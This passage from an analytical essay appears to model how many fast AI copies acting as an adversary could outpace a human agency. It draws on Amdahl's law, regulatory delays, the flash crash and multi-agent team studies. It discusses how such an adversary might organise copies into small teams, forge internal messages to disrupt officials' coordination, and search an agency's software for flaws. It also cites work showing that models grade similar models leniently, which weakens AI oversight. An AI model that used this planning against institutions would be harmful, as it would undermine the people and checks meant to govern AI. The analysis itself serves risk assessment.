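If the copies in the earlier example sat idle whenever they had to wait, a 20% share of waiting would cut their advantage from 97 to about 35. However, they could work on other projects while they wait, as a lawyer does between hearings. Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but an AI with plenty of projects can still use nearly all its hours.

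How much of a task is spent waiting also depends on what the adversary is trying to do. To open a bank or sell a drug, it needs a licence and must wait for the regulator. Searching an agency's software for flaws requires hardly anything from the outside world, so almost the whole task speeds up.

### Institutional time and the Bun port

Government procedures are slow compared with people or machines. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 new regulations and found that they had taken about four years on average. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. In 2012, the office reported that federal workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average.

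Contested court cases take a similar time. A civil case that goes to trial in a US federal court typically takes two to three years or more to get there. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In August 2024 the judge ruled that Google had broken the law, and he decided on the remedies more than a year later.

US agencies often give the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. In that time, a single copy of an adversarial AI running nonstop at ten times human speed does 14,400 hours of work, as much as an official does in eight years. Over a four-year rule-making, it does nearly 200 years' worth.

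The rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is a clear recent example of how fast AI can work. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would need a full year to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another language, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* He then used Claude to translate them into Rust in 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026, and described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

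The job needed few copies. Willison (2026) reports a total of 690 million output tokens and far more input tokens, at a combined list price of about $165,000. Over 11 days, the output averaged about 725 tokens a second, roughly what 20 copies would produce if each wrote 35 tokens a second without stopping.

The AI translated the code about 33 times as fast as Sumner's estimate of a year. Getting it to users took longer. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on 17 June, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed. Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the wider public was still waiting for a stable release on 27 July. The number of unmerged changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in less than three weeks.

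Sumner had promised the release for 7 July. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the dates that followed, ending on 17 August with a promise of "tomorrow". If we count the 106 days from the start of the port to that date, the project was at most about 3.4 times as fast as a year-long rewrite. This count is harsh, because the release also contained thousands of other fixes and a human team might have needed extra time before release too. But from Amdahl's law, we would expect such a delay when writing the code speeds up more than the work that has to follow.

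Regulation would not speed up as much as the Bun port did. In the port, the old program already defined what the new one had to do, so the copies could test their work against it. An agency writing a rule has to choose between people who want different things, and the comment period exists so that they can object. US law also requires most rules to be published at least 30 days before they take effect, and major rules at least 60. An agency could use AI to draft the text and sort the comments, but it can't shorten these periods much without defeating their purpose.

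Institutions can move faster when they have set up emergency powers in advance. A US judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash in March 2019, though other countries had acted sooner. It then took 20 months to decide that the aircraft could fly again. Temporary measures like these give an institution time for slower deliberation.

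### The flash crash

An institution can also make a faster opponent wait. Stock exchanges have had to do this because computer programs trade much faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and regained most of the loss within minutes.

In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced much of the fall to a fund company's automated order to sell about $4.1 billion of futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade and hold contracts for only moments, bought some of these futures and quickly began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

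At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. A person can barely read a headline in five seconds, but trading programs can react in thousandths of a second, so the pause gave buyers a chance to return. The exchange didn't need to know who was selling or why, because it had written the rule in advance and every trade in these futures had to pass through its computers.

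The pause didn't cover the stock exchanges, where many individual shares kept falling and some traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from recent values. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a trial of five-minute halts for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. The regulator took only five weeks, partly because everybody had seen the failure and exchanges already understood the remedy.

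Identifying people took much longer. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by using a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Researchers dispute how much he contributed to the crash, but the exchange's safeguard had worked without anyone knowing that.

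A halt increases the share of the adversary's task spent waiting. If an institution can make waiting account for half of the time a person needs for the task, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast adversary finishes only twice as fast as that person. Halts also harm the institution, because honest users have to wait too. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and the halts made some funds harder to price.

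An adversary could trigger trading halts on purpose to cause disruption, or stay below the threshold that triggers them. Exchanges can automatically detect a 10% price fall over five minutes, but a tax authority has no equivalent signal for thousands of false returns that each look ordinary. The authority could delay all refunds by a month to slow the fraud and give its staff time to investigate, but every honest taxpayer owed a refund would also have to wait.

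## A model of when a human organisation outperforms AI copies

Counting working hours treats workers as interchangeable, so it leaves out what a group gains when its members are good at different things. It also relies on a guess about what the group loses as it grows. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas and colleagues, includes both effects in one formula. The paper is about how AI might change firms and wages, but the formula is also relevant to step 4 of the argument because it shows how good AI copies would have to be to outperform an organisation of people.

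### Why organisations stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he traced the question to a puzzle from his student days. Lenin had said that Russia would run its economy as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this impossible. Yet managers in the West planned what went on inside some very large factories.

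Coase argued that firms exist because markets cost something to use. People have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and settle disputes. A firm avoids much of this because its employees agree once, in general terms, to follow instructions. But as a firm grows, each further task costs more to organise, and its managers make more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. The firm stops growing when buying the next thing it needs would cost no more than doing the work in-house.

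Coase expected inventions such as the telephone to make firms larger by making distant work easier to direct, unless they cut the cost of using markets even more. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that AI could also make firms larger. Artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, so one firm might take on many more kinds of work.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, described an extreme case of these problems in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Colleagues who are already too busy have to train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to consult. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who might need to consult each other from 45 to 190. AI copies avoid most of the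 training, but they still have to divide the work and keep one another informed.

### Competence, coordination and the best size

Imas and colleagues separate two abilities. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes passing on information without losing the details, understanding what colleagues expect and keeping to a common aim. Their example uses this formula:

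output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^c ÷ (1+m)

Here L is the group's competence, m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The constant φ, which Imas and colleagues set at 7/4, determines how much a group gains by dividing its work.

Competence multiplies everything else. The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. It is 2.4 for one worker, 4.5 for six, and never more than 5.75. The third factor is the gain from building on colleagues' work. The final division by 1 + m represents attention, which each worker has to spread over more and more colleagues.

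If c is 1, the last two factors cancel out. If c is lower, the loss of attention outweighs the help from colleagues, and the gap widens as the group grows. At c = 0.75, the two factors together reduce output per worker by 39% in a group of six and by 68% in a group of a hundred.

The best size is the one with the highest output per worker. It is easiest to find from the logarithm of the formula:

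log L + φm/(1+m) − (1−c) log(1+m)

As m increases, this changes at the rate φ/(1+m)² − (1−c)/(1+m). The first term is the additional gain from dividing the work and the second is the additional loss from coordinating it. The gain is larger in small groups and the loss in big ones, so output per worker peaks where they are equal, at 1 + m = φ/(1−c). Therefore:

best size = φ/(1−c) − 1

This gives a best group size of 6 workers at c = 0.75, about 57 at c = 0.97 and 174 at c = 0.99. At c = 1 or above there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the group grows.

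The best team size does not depend on competence, L, because competence raises output by the same proportion at every size. If AI copies became seven times as competent without coordinating any better, they would produce seven times as much, in teams of the same size as before.

This conclusion assumes the two abilities are separate, which may be wrong. A more competent AI might write clearer instructions for the next copy and notice more of the errors it receives. Greater competence would then raise c as well.

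### Coders and writers

The main example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. Their product needs both skills, as software needs documentation. Imas and colleagues therefore measure a group's competence by the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which stays close to the lower of the two. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

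Everyone's coordination is 0.75, so the best team size is six. The same twelve people produce very different amounts depending on how they are grouped.

| Arrangement | Competence | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people working alone | 1.8 | 43.6 |
| Six coders in one team, six writers in another | 1.8 | 59.5 |
| One mixed team of twelve | 5 | 158.9 |
| Two mixed teams of six | 5 | 165.3 |

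People produce about a third more when they work in teams of similar people. Mixing the teams then nearly triples their output, though nobody gets better at coding or writing. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence".

They then add two coordinators, who score only 1 on each task but 0.97 at coordination. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.3. When one joins each mixed team, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0, about 8 for each coordinator. A test of individual skill would rank these two people last. In a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the same three researchers argue that, for the same reason, tests of an AI working alone miss much of what matters.

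Identical copies can't make this gain, because the average of identical scores is the same score. If a copy scores 5 at both tasks, its competence is 5 whether it works alone or in a team. A thousand copies of a coder still average 9 and 1, so their competence is 1.8. Copies can divide their work, but they can't make up for one another's weaknesses, just as Hong and Page's identical problem solvers all got stuck in the same places.

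People therefore keep an advantage for a while after AI has overtaken them individually. Copies with the average person's competence (1.69) and coordination (0.78) produce 4.9 each in teams of seven, compared with 13.8 for each member of a mixed human team. With the same coordination, the copies would need a competence of about 4.7 to match that output. At competence levels between 1.8 and 4.7, each copy is more competent than any of the people, but the human team still produces more per member.

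The size of this advantage depends heavily on how uneven people's skills are. Suppose the coders scored 9 and 5 instead of 9 and 1, and the writers the reverse. A person alone would have a competence of 6.4 and a mixed team 7, so mixing would add only 9%.

According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀*, the same research group tested 100 real people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary skills did 32% better than random pairs. The first result is surprising because psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The 32% gain is far smaller than the near-tripling in the example, although random pairs are harder to beat than two people with the same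 strengths because they already have some variety.

In another respect, the example is unfair to people, because averaging the scores assumes that everyone spends half their time on each task, including the one they are bad at. If the coders only coded and the writers only wrote, a mixed team's competence would be 9 on the same scale. The copies would then need about 8.4 to catch up, so they would have to be nearly as good as the best specialist at both tasks.

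### Four levels of AI

Imas and colleagues define four regimes by how AI compares with individual people and whether its coordination exceeds 1. Minimal AGI is at least as competent and as well coordinated as the average person, but not better than the best person at every task. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at every task, but its coordination is at most 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but doesn't beat the best people at every task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats everyone at every task and has coordination above 1. This is a lower standard than that of Genewein and colleagues, who compare ASI with tens of thousands of experts working together.

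| | Competence | Coordination | Best size | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed human team | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 35.2 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | no limit | no limit |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | no limit | no limit |

Once coordination passes 1, every additional copy makes the others more productive. The change is hard to see in a small group. The next table shows output per copy just below and just above this threshold, for copies with the average person's competence.

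| Copies in one group | c = 0.95 | c = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 19.4 |

The better coordinators produce only 27% more with ten copies but four times as much with a million, so tests of only small teams could easily miss the difference. At c = 1.05, copies no more competent than an average person overtake the mixed human team at a group size of about 1,150, but at c = 0.95 they never do.

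In a market large enough to absorb the output, AI firms with coordination below 1 stay small and grow in number. Above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the market, because splitting it up would lose the advantage of size. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition among AI providers would probably prevent such a takeover in practice.

But AI can outperform people without passing the threshold of 1. Supercompetent AI working in groups of seven produces more than twice as much per member as the mixed human team. In another example, copies with a competence of 4 overtake the human team when the copies' coordination reaches 0.852. At that point, if people and copies cost the same, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. The threshold determines whether AI organisations grow without limit, but they may overtake human ones long before reaching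 it.

### From competing firms to an adversary

The twelve specialists still have jobs in all four of the main regimes, even under ASI, but this is mostly because of price. When AI is supercompetent, specialists find work in a smaller market by accepting a wage of 0.39, while a copy costs 1 to run. At that wage they produce as much per unit of cost as AI does. This matters to a buyer, but low wages give an adversary no reason to leave an agency alone.

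The better comparison is between what the two sides can produce. Suppose the agency's 5,000 officials work in mixed teams of six, and its adversary's 10,000 copies are minimal AGI in teams of seven. If the teams' outputs add up and every worker puts in the same hours, the agency, with half as many workers, produces about 68,900 and the copies 49,500.

But each copy also does the equivalent of about 49 times as many hours as an official, because it runs around the clock at ten times human speed. This puts the AI ahead by 35 to 1. Complementary skills have reduced its advantage from 97 to 1, which helps the agency but is nowhere near enough. Those skills would protect the agency much better against a slower adversary, or in work where speed hardly helps.

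The best size also matters less to an adversary than to a firm. A firm pays for every worker, so it wants high output per worker. An adversary that already controls the hardware may care only about total output, which always rises with size in this formula. At c = 0.75, doubling a large group still raises its output by about 68%. Such an adversary with a million copies would therefore use them all, in many small teams if the job can be divided and in one big group if it can't.

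In the second arrangement, where each side works as one body, the 5,000 officials would produce only about 17,100 and the 10,000 copies about 13,000, roughly a quarter of what they would produce in small teams. These figures may still be too high, because Brooks described projects in which more people achieved less in total, and the formula doesn't allow for that.

The formula fits real agencies badly. It makes 5,000 people the best size only if their coordination is 0.99965. Large organisations use hierarchies, files and standing rules so that most of their staff never need to consult one another. Imas and colleagues represent the effect of this structure by a single number instead of modelling it. They call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and present the results as consequences of their assumptions, not forecasts.

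The particular numbers therefore matter little. If φ were 3 instead of 7/4, the best size at c = 0.75 would be 11 instead of 6. The threshold at 1 is more robust because it does not depend on φ, and a more general version of the model has the same kind of threshold.

The AI copies don't have to be identical, either. The main model includes only one type of AI, but an operator could train one version to code and another to write, or combine models from different developers. Two versions with the coders' and writers' scores would reach the same competence of 5 as the mixed human team. Telling one copy to act as a lawyer and another as an accountant would probably help less, since it changes what they work on more than what they are good at. But an operator who finds a useful combination of specialists can copy the whole team, while an agency that needs another good forensic accountant has to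 find one. I therefore expect complementary skills to give people only a temporary advantage.

In the model, no firm can damage another firm's coordination, but an adversary can try to, for example by forging messages between departments or giving officials reasons to distrust one another. If an agency's coordination fell from 0.75 to 0.5, each team of six would lose 39% of its output, while a single body of 5,000 would lose 88%. An agency that can fall back on small, self-sufficient teams is therefore much harder to disrupt in this way. The model also adds up output, but the total may not decide a conflict, because a defender may lose if even one intrusion succeeds.

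Whether copies could ever pass the threshold is an empirical question. Imas and colleagues think they could, because copies can hand over their complete working state, whereas people have to summarise, and because copies have no careers to pursue. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that any group with a goal faces the same basic organising problems, whether its members are people or machines, and finds that recorded failures of AI teams fit these problems almost perfectly.

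It is also uncertain whether AI copies would share a common aim. In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) suggests thinking of groups of AI instances as organisations, and thinks it matters which notion of self the AIs adopt. If each copy identified only with its own task, the operator would face some of the same problems as an employer whose staff put their own departments first. In early experiments, the coordination of current AI was well below 1.

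## Whether copies of one AI work well together

Large organisations lose much of their output because their employees differ from one another, and so misunderstand each other, hide bad news and compete for promotion. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so several writers expect them to lose far less when they work together. If so, copies might one day coordinate well enough that each additional one makes the others more productive. Experiments with agent teams have had mixed results so far.

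### Why copies might coordinate better than people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, and expected such a group to avoid the conflicts of purpose that slow down human organisations. Shulman's earlier paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), described how this might work with emulations of human brains. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that save for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, before experience could change its values. All the copies would begin with the same motives and loyalties, which the operator could test in advance with staged situations. A government could staff its whole bureaucracy and police force with such copies.

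Cooperation between copies depends on their accepting deletion for the good of the group. Shulman points out that an emulation that cared mainly about itself would rather escape than be deleted. He thought some people would be suitable to emulate, partly because many philosophers believe that a person could survive being destroyed and exactly copied elsewhere. That is little evidence about language models, which aren't emulations of anyone.

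In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that copies of a future AI model could work well together. He imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive. The human chief executive sees filtered reports, but the copies could review every product and pass what they learned to a central model. They would exchange the numbers that a model computes internally instead of putting their findings into words, so almost nothing would be lost. Patel also expects the copies to avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. He is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly like this. He also sees an advantage in words, because writing a short message forces the sender to work out what matters.

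Sharing everything would take a lot of computing power in any case. If 10,000 copies each had 8,000 tokens of findings, a copy would have to read 80 million tokens to see them all. That is 625 times the longest request in Epoch AI's estimate of how many copies the world's chips could run, and the chips can run far fewer copies when requests are longer. Copies in a large group would therefore have to summarise their findings, much as people do.

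### When a team does better than one agent

The experiments below show what happens when current models divide up a job. The agents exchange text, so the experiments don't test Patel's idea of direct sharing.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares single agents with four types of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step combines their results. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages. A hybrid team has a manager, but the other agents also have some direct contact with each other. The first version of the paper covered 180 combinations of task, model and arrangement, and the current one covers 260. Each team shared roughly as many steps as a single agent could take alone. The table shows how the teams' average success rates differed from the single agents'.

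| Task | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because different agents could search news and company filings at the same time. The planning tasks could not be usefully divided in this way. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third move the blocks and craft the wall. The agents' messages used up steps that the task needed.

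An adversary could avoid this loss by giving the job to one copy, but then its other copies would contribute nothing. An adversary with idle hardware could also let every copy take as many steps as needed, so its teams might perform better than those tested under the fixed budget.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. In the 180-combination version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a formula based on features of the task and team explained about half of the variation in performance. In the version with two more sets of tasks, it explained 37% of the variation but still picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

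The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens agents used, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The independent teams also had no way to catch mistakes, because the final step joined their results together without comparing them.

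Brooks's warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later seems to apply to agents too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built web applications, the tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. If eight were the best size in Imas and colleagues' formula, the agents' coordination would be about 0.81, close to the 0.78 of the average person in their example. The comparison is rough because tokens measure resources used, not output.

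### Discussion compared with voting

Five agents that debate a question produce five times as many answers as one agent, and voting on those answers would help even without the debate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) therefore re-examined nine published studies to see whether communication added anything beyond the extra computing.

In one of these studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote on five agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. When the same agents debated, the result was right 71.5% of the time, so the discussion undid part of the gain from asking five times.

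Across 474 comparisons, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that could sample several answers or use a matched amount of computing. The average gap was only 1.2 points in the 114 comparisons that matched a specific resource. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine studies aren't a random sample, since six were sceptical audits. The audit also took only 18 comparisons from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, all on software engineering and command-line tasks, so its average leaves out the large gain in financial analysis.

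#### Why messages may add nothing

*PACE* includes a proof that messages can't add information when all agents hold the same evidence. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that everyone has, X the evidence that only some agents have, and M all the messages. The expression I(Y; M | S) stands for how much the messages reveal about the answer to somebody who already knows S. Since agents can write messages only from the evidence they hold, plus random variation unrelated to the answer:

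I(Y; M | S) ≤ I(Y; X | S)

If nobody has relevant private evidence, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too. For example, if five copies read the same tax file and then write to one another, they can't discover anything about it that a perfect reader of the file couldn't.

The proof doesn't rule out that discussion helps, because real models aren't perfect readers and one copy may point out a clause that another missed. But it implies that any benefit comes from extra thinking rather than new information, and a single copy can also think for longer or try again. The proof also assumes that agents get no outside feedback, such as a test that shows whether a program runs.

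Discussion can even make a group less accurate. In a simple model from the same paper, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The share of agents who are right then moves towards a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the share moves towards 75%, so a group that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 85% gets worse. This fits the finding that teams help least when single agents are already good. If agents can test their answers, they seldom abandon a correct one, so b falls and a/(a + b) approaches 100%.

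Discussion also makes agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. When five copies of a small Llama model debated multiple-choice questions, they were unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% when the five answers were given separately.

#### Copies with different evidence

Copies with different evidence can inform one another, but only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden profile like the one Stasser and Titus's students failed to solve. Five copies of the Llama model chose among four candidates. The facts given to all five favoured the wrong candidate, while the facts divided among them favoured the right one.

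One copy with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that each had part of the evidence were right only 18.2% of the time after three rounds of debate, which is worse than random guessing. Every copy mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. A second small model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, was always right when given the full evidence and never right when its copies had to combine it.

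Larger models may well do better. But these copies failed in much the same way as people even though they had no careers to protect, so having the same weights isn't enough to make agents share what they know. The single copy's success also shows that small cases can be easily fixed by giving one copy the whole file.

### Many small teams

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from teamwork. Its agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs for AI chips, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a browser flaw patched in 2024. Each agent had 12 hours and could submit solutions to an automatic scorer as it worked. Members of a team shared a forum and had no manager or assigned roles.

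The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of 100 on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat the single teams by 8% to 30%.

Their explanation uses the same mathematics as Miles's model of choosing the best of many ideas. Working in a team raises the average score of an attempt, while running more separate attempts raises the best score. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. From these figures, the model predicts a score of about 82 for the best of 100 agents and about 92 for the best of ten teams, a gain of 13%. The measured gain was 17%. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt,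 so its expected score is just the average for teams of that size. On all four tasks, that average was lower than the average for teams of 64.

The forum posts suggest why small teams did well and large ones stopped improving. Agents reported what they had tried and how it scored, and others built on it. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads good ideas quickly but also draws everyone towards one approach, and a team of 100 loses far more variety that way than a team of ten. But the evidence on large teams is limited. Wang and colleagues tested each team size only one to five times per task, and the forum's index showed members of the largest teams only the newest and unread posts.

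#### Why both results can be true

The proof in *PACE* doesn't apply to these tasks. The agents start with the same description, but each runs its own experiments and soon knows things the others don't. The scorer also gives them outside feedback, so they can tell a real discovery from a persuasive mistake. *PACE* lists divided evidence and outside checks among the ways communication can help. The scorer also picks out the best solution even if only one agent finds it, whereas that agent would lose a majority vote.

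The scorer may also explain why managers helped in one set of experiments and hurt in the other. Centralised teams did best at financial analysis, where the manager's checks were useful. When Wang and colleagues added a manager on three of their tasks, the teams did worse than teams without one, and even worse than agents working separately. The scorer was already checking the workers' output, and the workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's findings only through it.

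An adversary would therefore gain most from teamwork on tasks where it can test its results, such as finding flaws in an agency's software. On the browser task, ten teams of ten agents scored 17% higher than 100 agents working separately.

Small teams can also make up for a weaker model. Teams of the small Qwen model did better than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks, at the same price. In the previous section's calculation, an adversary got far more out of its copies by organising them in small teams than in one large group. These experiments support using small teams for work that a program can score.

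### How similar the mistakes of AI models are

When no scorer is available, a group of copies has to pool its members' judgements, which helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

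*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models grade similar models more leniently. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Copies checking one another's work would probably miss mistakes for the same reason.

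For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. But a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

These agreement rates are a different measure from the correlation r in the formula for the effective number of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. It had nine models from seven families make judgments on tasks such as whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

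Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated three of Kohli's tests with 32 models and got almost the same effective number. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the formula to 21 AI judges that checked product descriptions. Some of the judges came from the same model family, so they are the closest thing here to copies.

| Panel | Judges | Correlation r | Effective number | Ceiling (1/r) |
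|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, AI models | 9 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 2.5 to 2.0 | 3.0 to 2.3 |
| Li and colleagues, AI models | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.2 to 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, all pairs | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *SynthAVE*, same family only | – | 0.53 | – | 1.9 |
| Kohli, people | 10 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 5.8 to 4.0 | 12 to 6 |

The correlations for people and for the panel of 32 come from running the formula backwards.

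By these figures, any number of models from one family would count as fewer than two independent judges, while a large group of people could count as 6 to 12. The errors of true copies might be even more alike. Still, as the debate example showed, a vote among five answers from one model can be clearly more accurate than a single answer, because the model's answers vary at random.

The comparison probably favours people too much. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be ambiguous sentences that the models read differently from most people. Li and colleagues get effective sizes between 2.3 and 6.5 when they compare the models' answers with the whole spread of human opinion. An AI judge may also be accurate enough to beat a panel of people without help from its copies.

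Making the models' errors more independent is hard. When Kohli reworded the instructions, the correlation hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Choosing panel members carefully seems more promising. By swapping at most two models, Li and colleagues increased one measure of a small panel's effective size by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy.

Open-ended work may allow more variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers even to creative requests, such as requests for metaphors about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study measured similarity against answers to unrelated requests, a standard by which any two answers to the same request will look alike. They found that some similarity remains under a stricter test,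 but that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers. An operator can therefore probably get a wider range of plans from its copies by asking for it, though the copies may still agree on the wrong plan.

### Whether shared weights mean a shared aim

In the five-step argument, all the copies count as one adversary because they share an aim. But copies with the same weights don't necessarily share an aim. Two exact copies of a selfish person would each want the last place in a lifeboat. Opposing lawyers can use the same AI model, and each copy will argue for its own client.

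Whether copies of a model work well together depends on what the model has learned to want. If every copy wants the same outcome in the world, such as the survival of a certain company, they can divide the work. But if each wants to complete its own assignment, their aims differ whenever their assignments do. Variengien raised this possibility about copies that identify with their own task.

Shulman gave a reason why even self-interested copies might come to cooperate. An emulation that cares equally about two future copies of itself will want them to care about each other, because otherwise they might waste effort on conflict, so it has a motive to change their values before they exist. Changing them requires foresight and some control over how copies turn out. An AI's developer has more of that control than the AI does, at least for now.

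The team experiments provide little evidence about conflicting aims, because the experimenters gave all the agents the same goal. The hidden-profile test does show that agents with a common goal can still coordinate poorly. But in July 2026, many agents coordinated during an evaluation without being told to, so an institution would be unwise to count on copies working against each other.

Long tasks make a shared aim harder to keep. Copies that work for months on different parts of a plan accumulate different instructions, messages and setbacks, any of which might change what they try to do. Shulman's remedy of replacing each copy with a fresh one would work for language models too, but each replacement would have to learn what its predecessor knew. The more of that knowledge an operator passes on, the more it risks also passing on whatever changed the old copy's behaviour.

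### Training copies to cooperate

Most of the agents in these experiments followed an arrangement that people had designed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes a commercial example, Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent passes parts of a question to other copies. Anthropic wrote the agents' roles into the instructions, including a role for handling citations, and specified how many copies to start. On the company's own test, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison has the weakness that *PACE* found in other studies.

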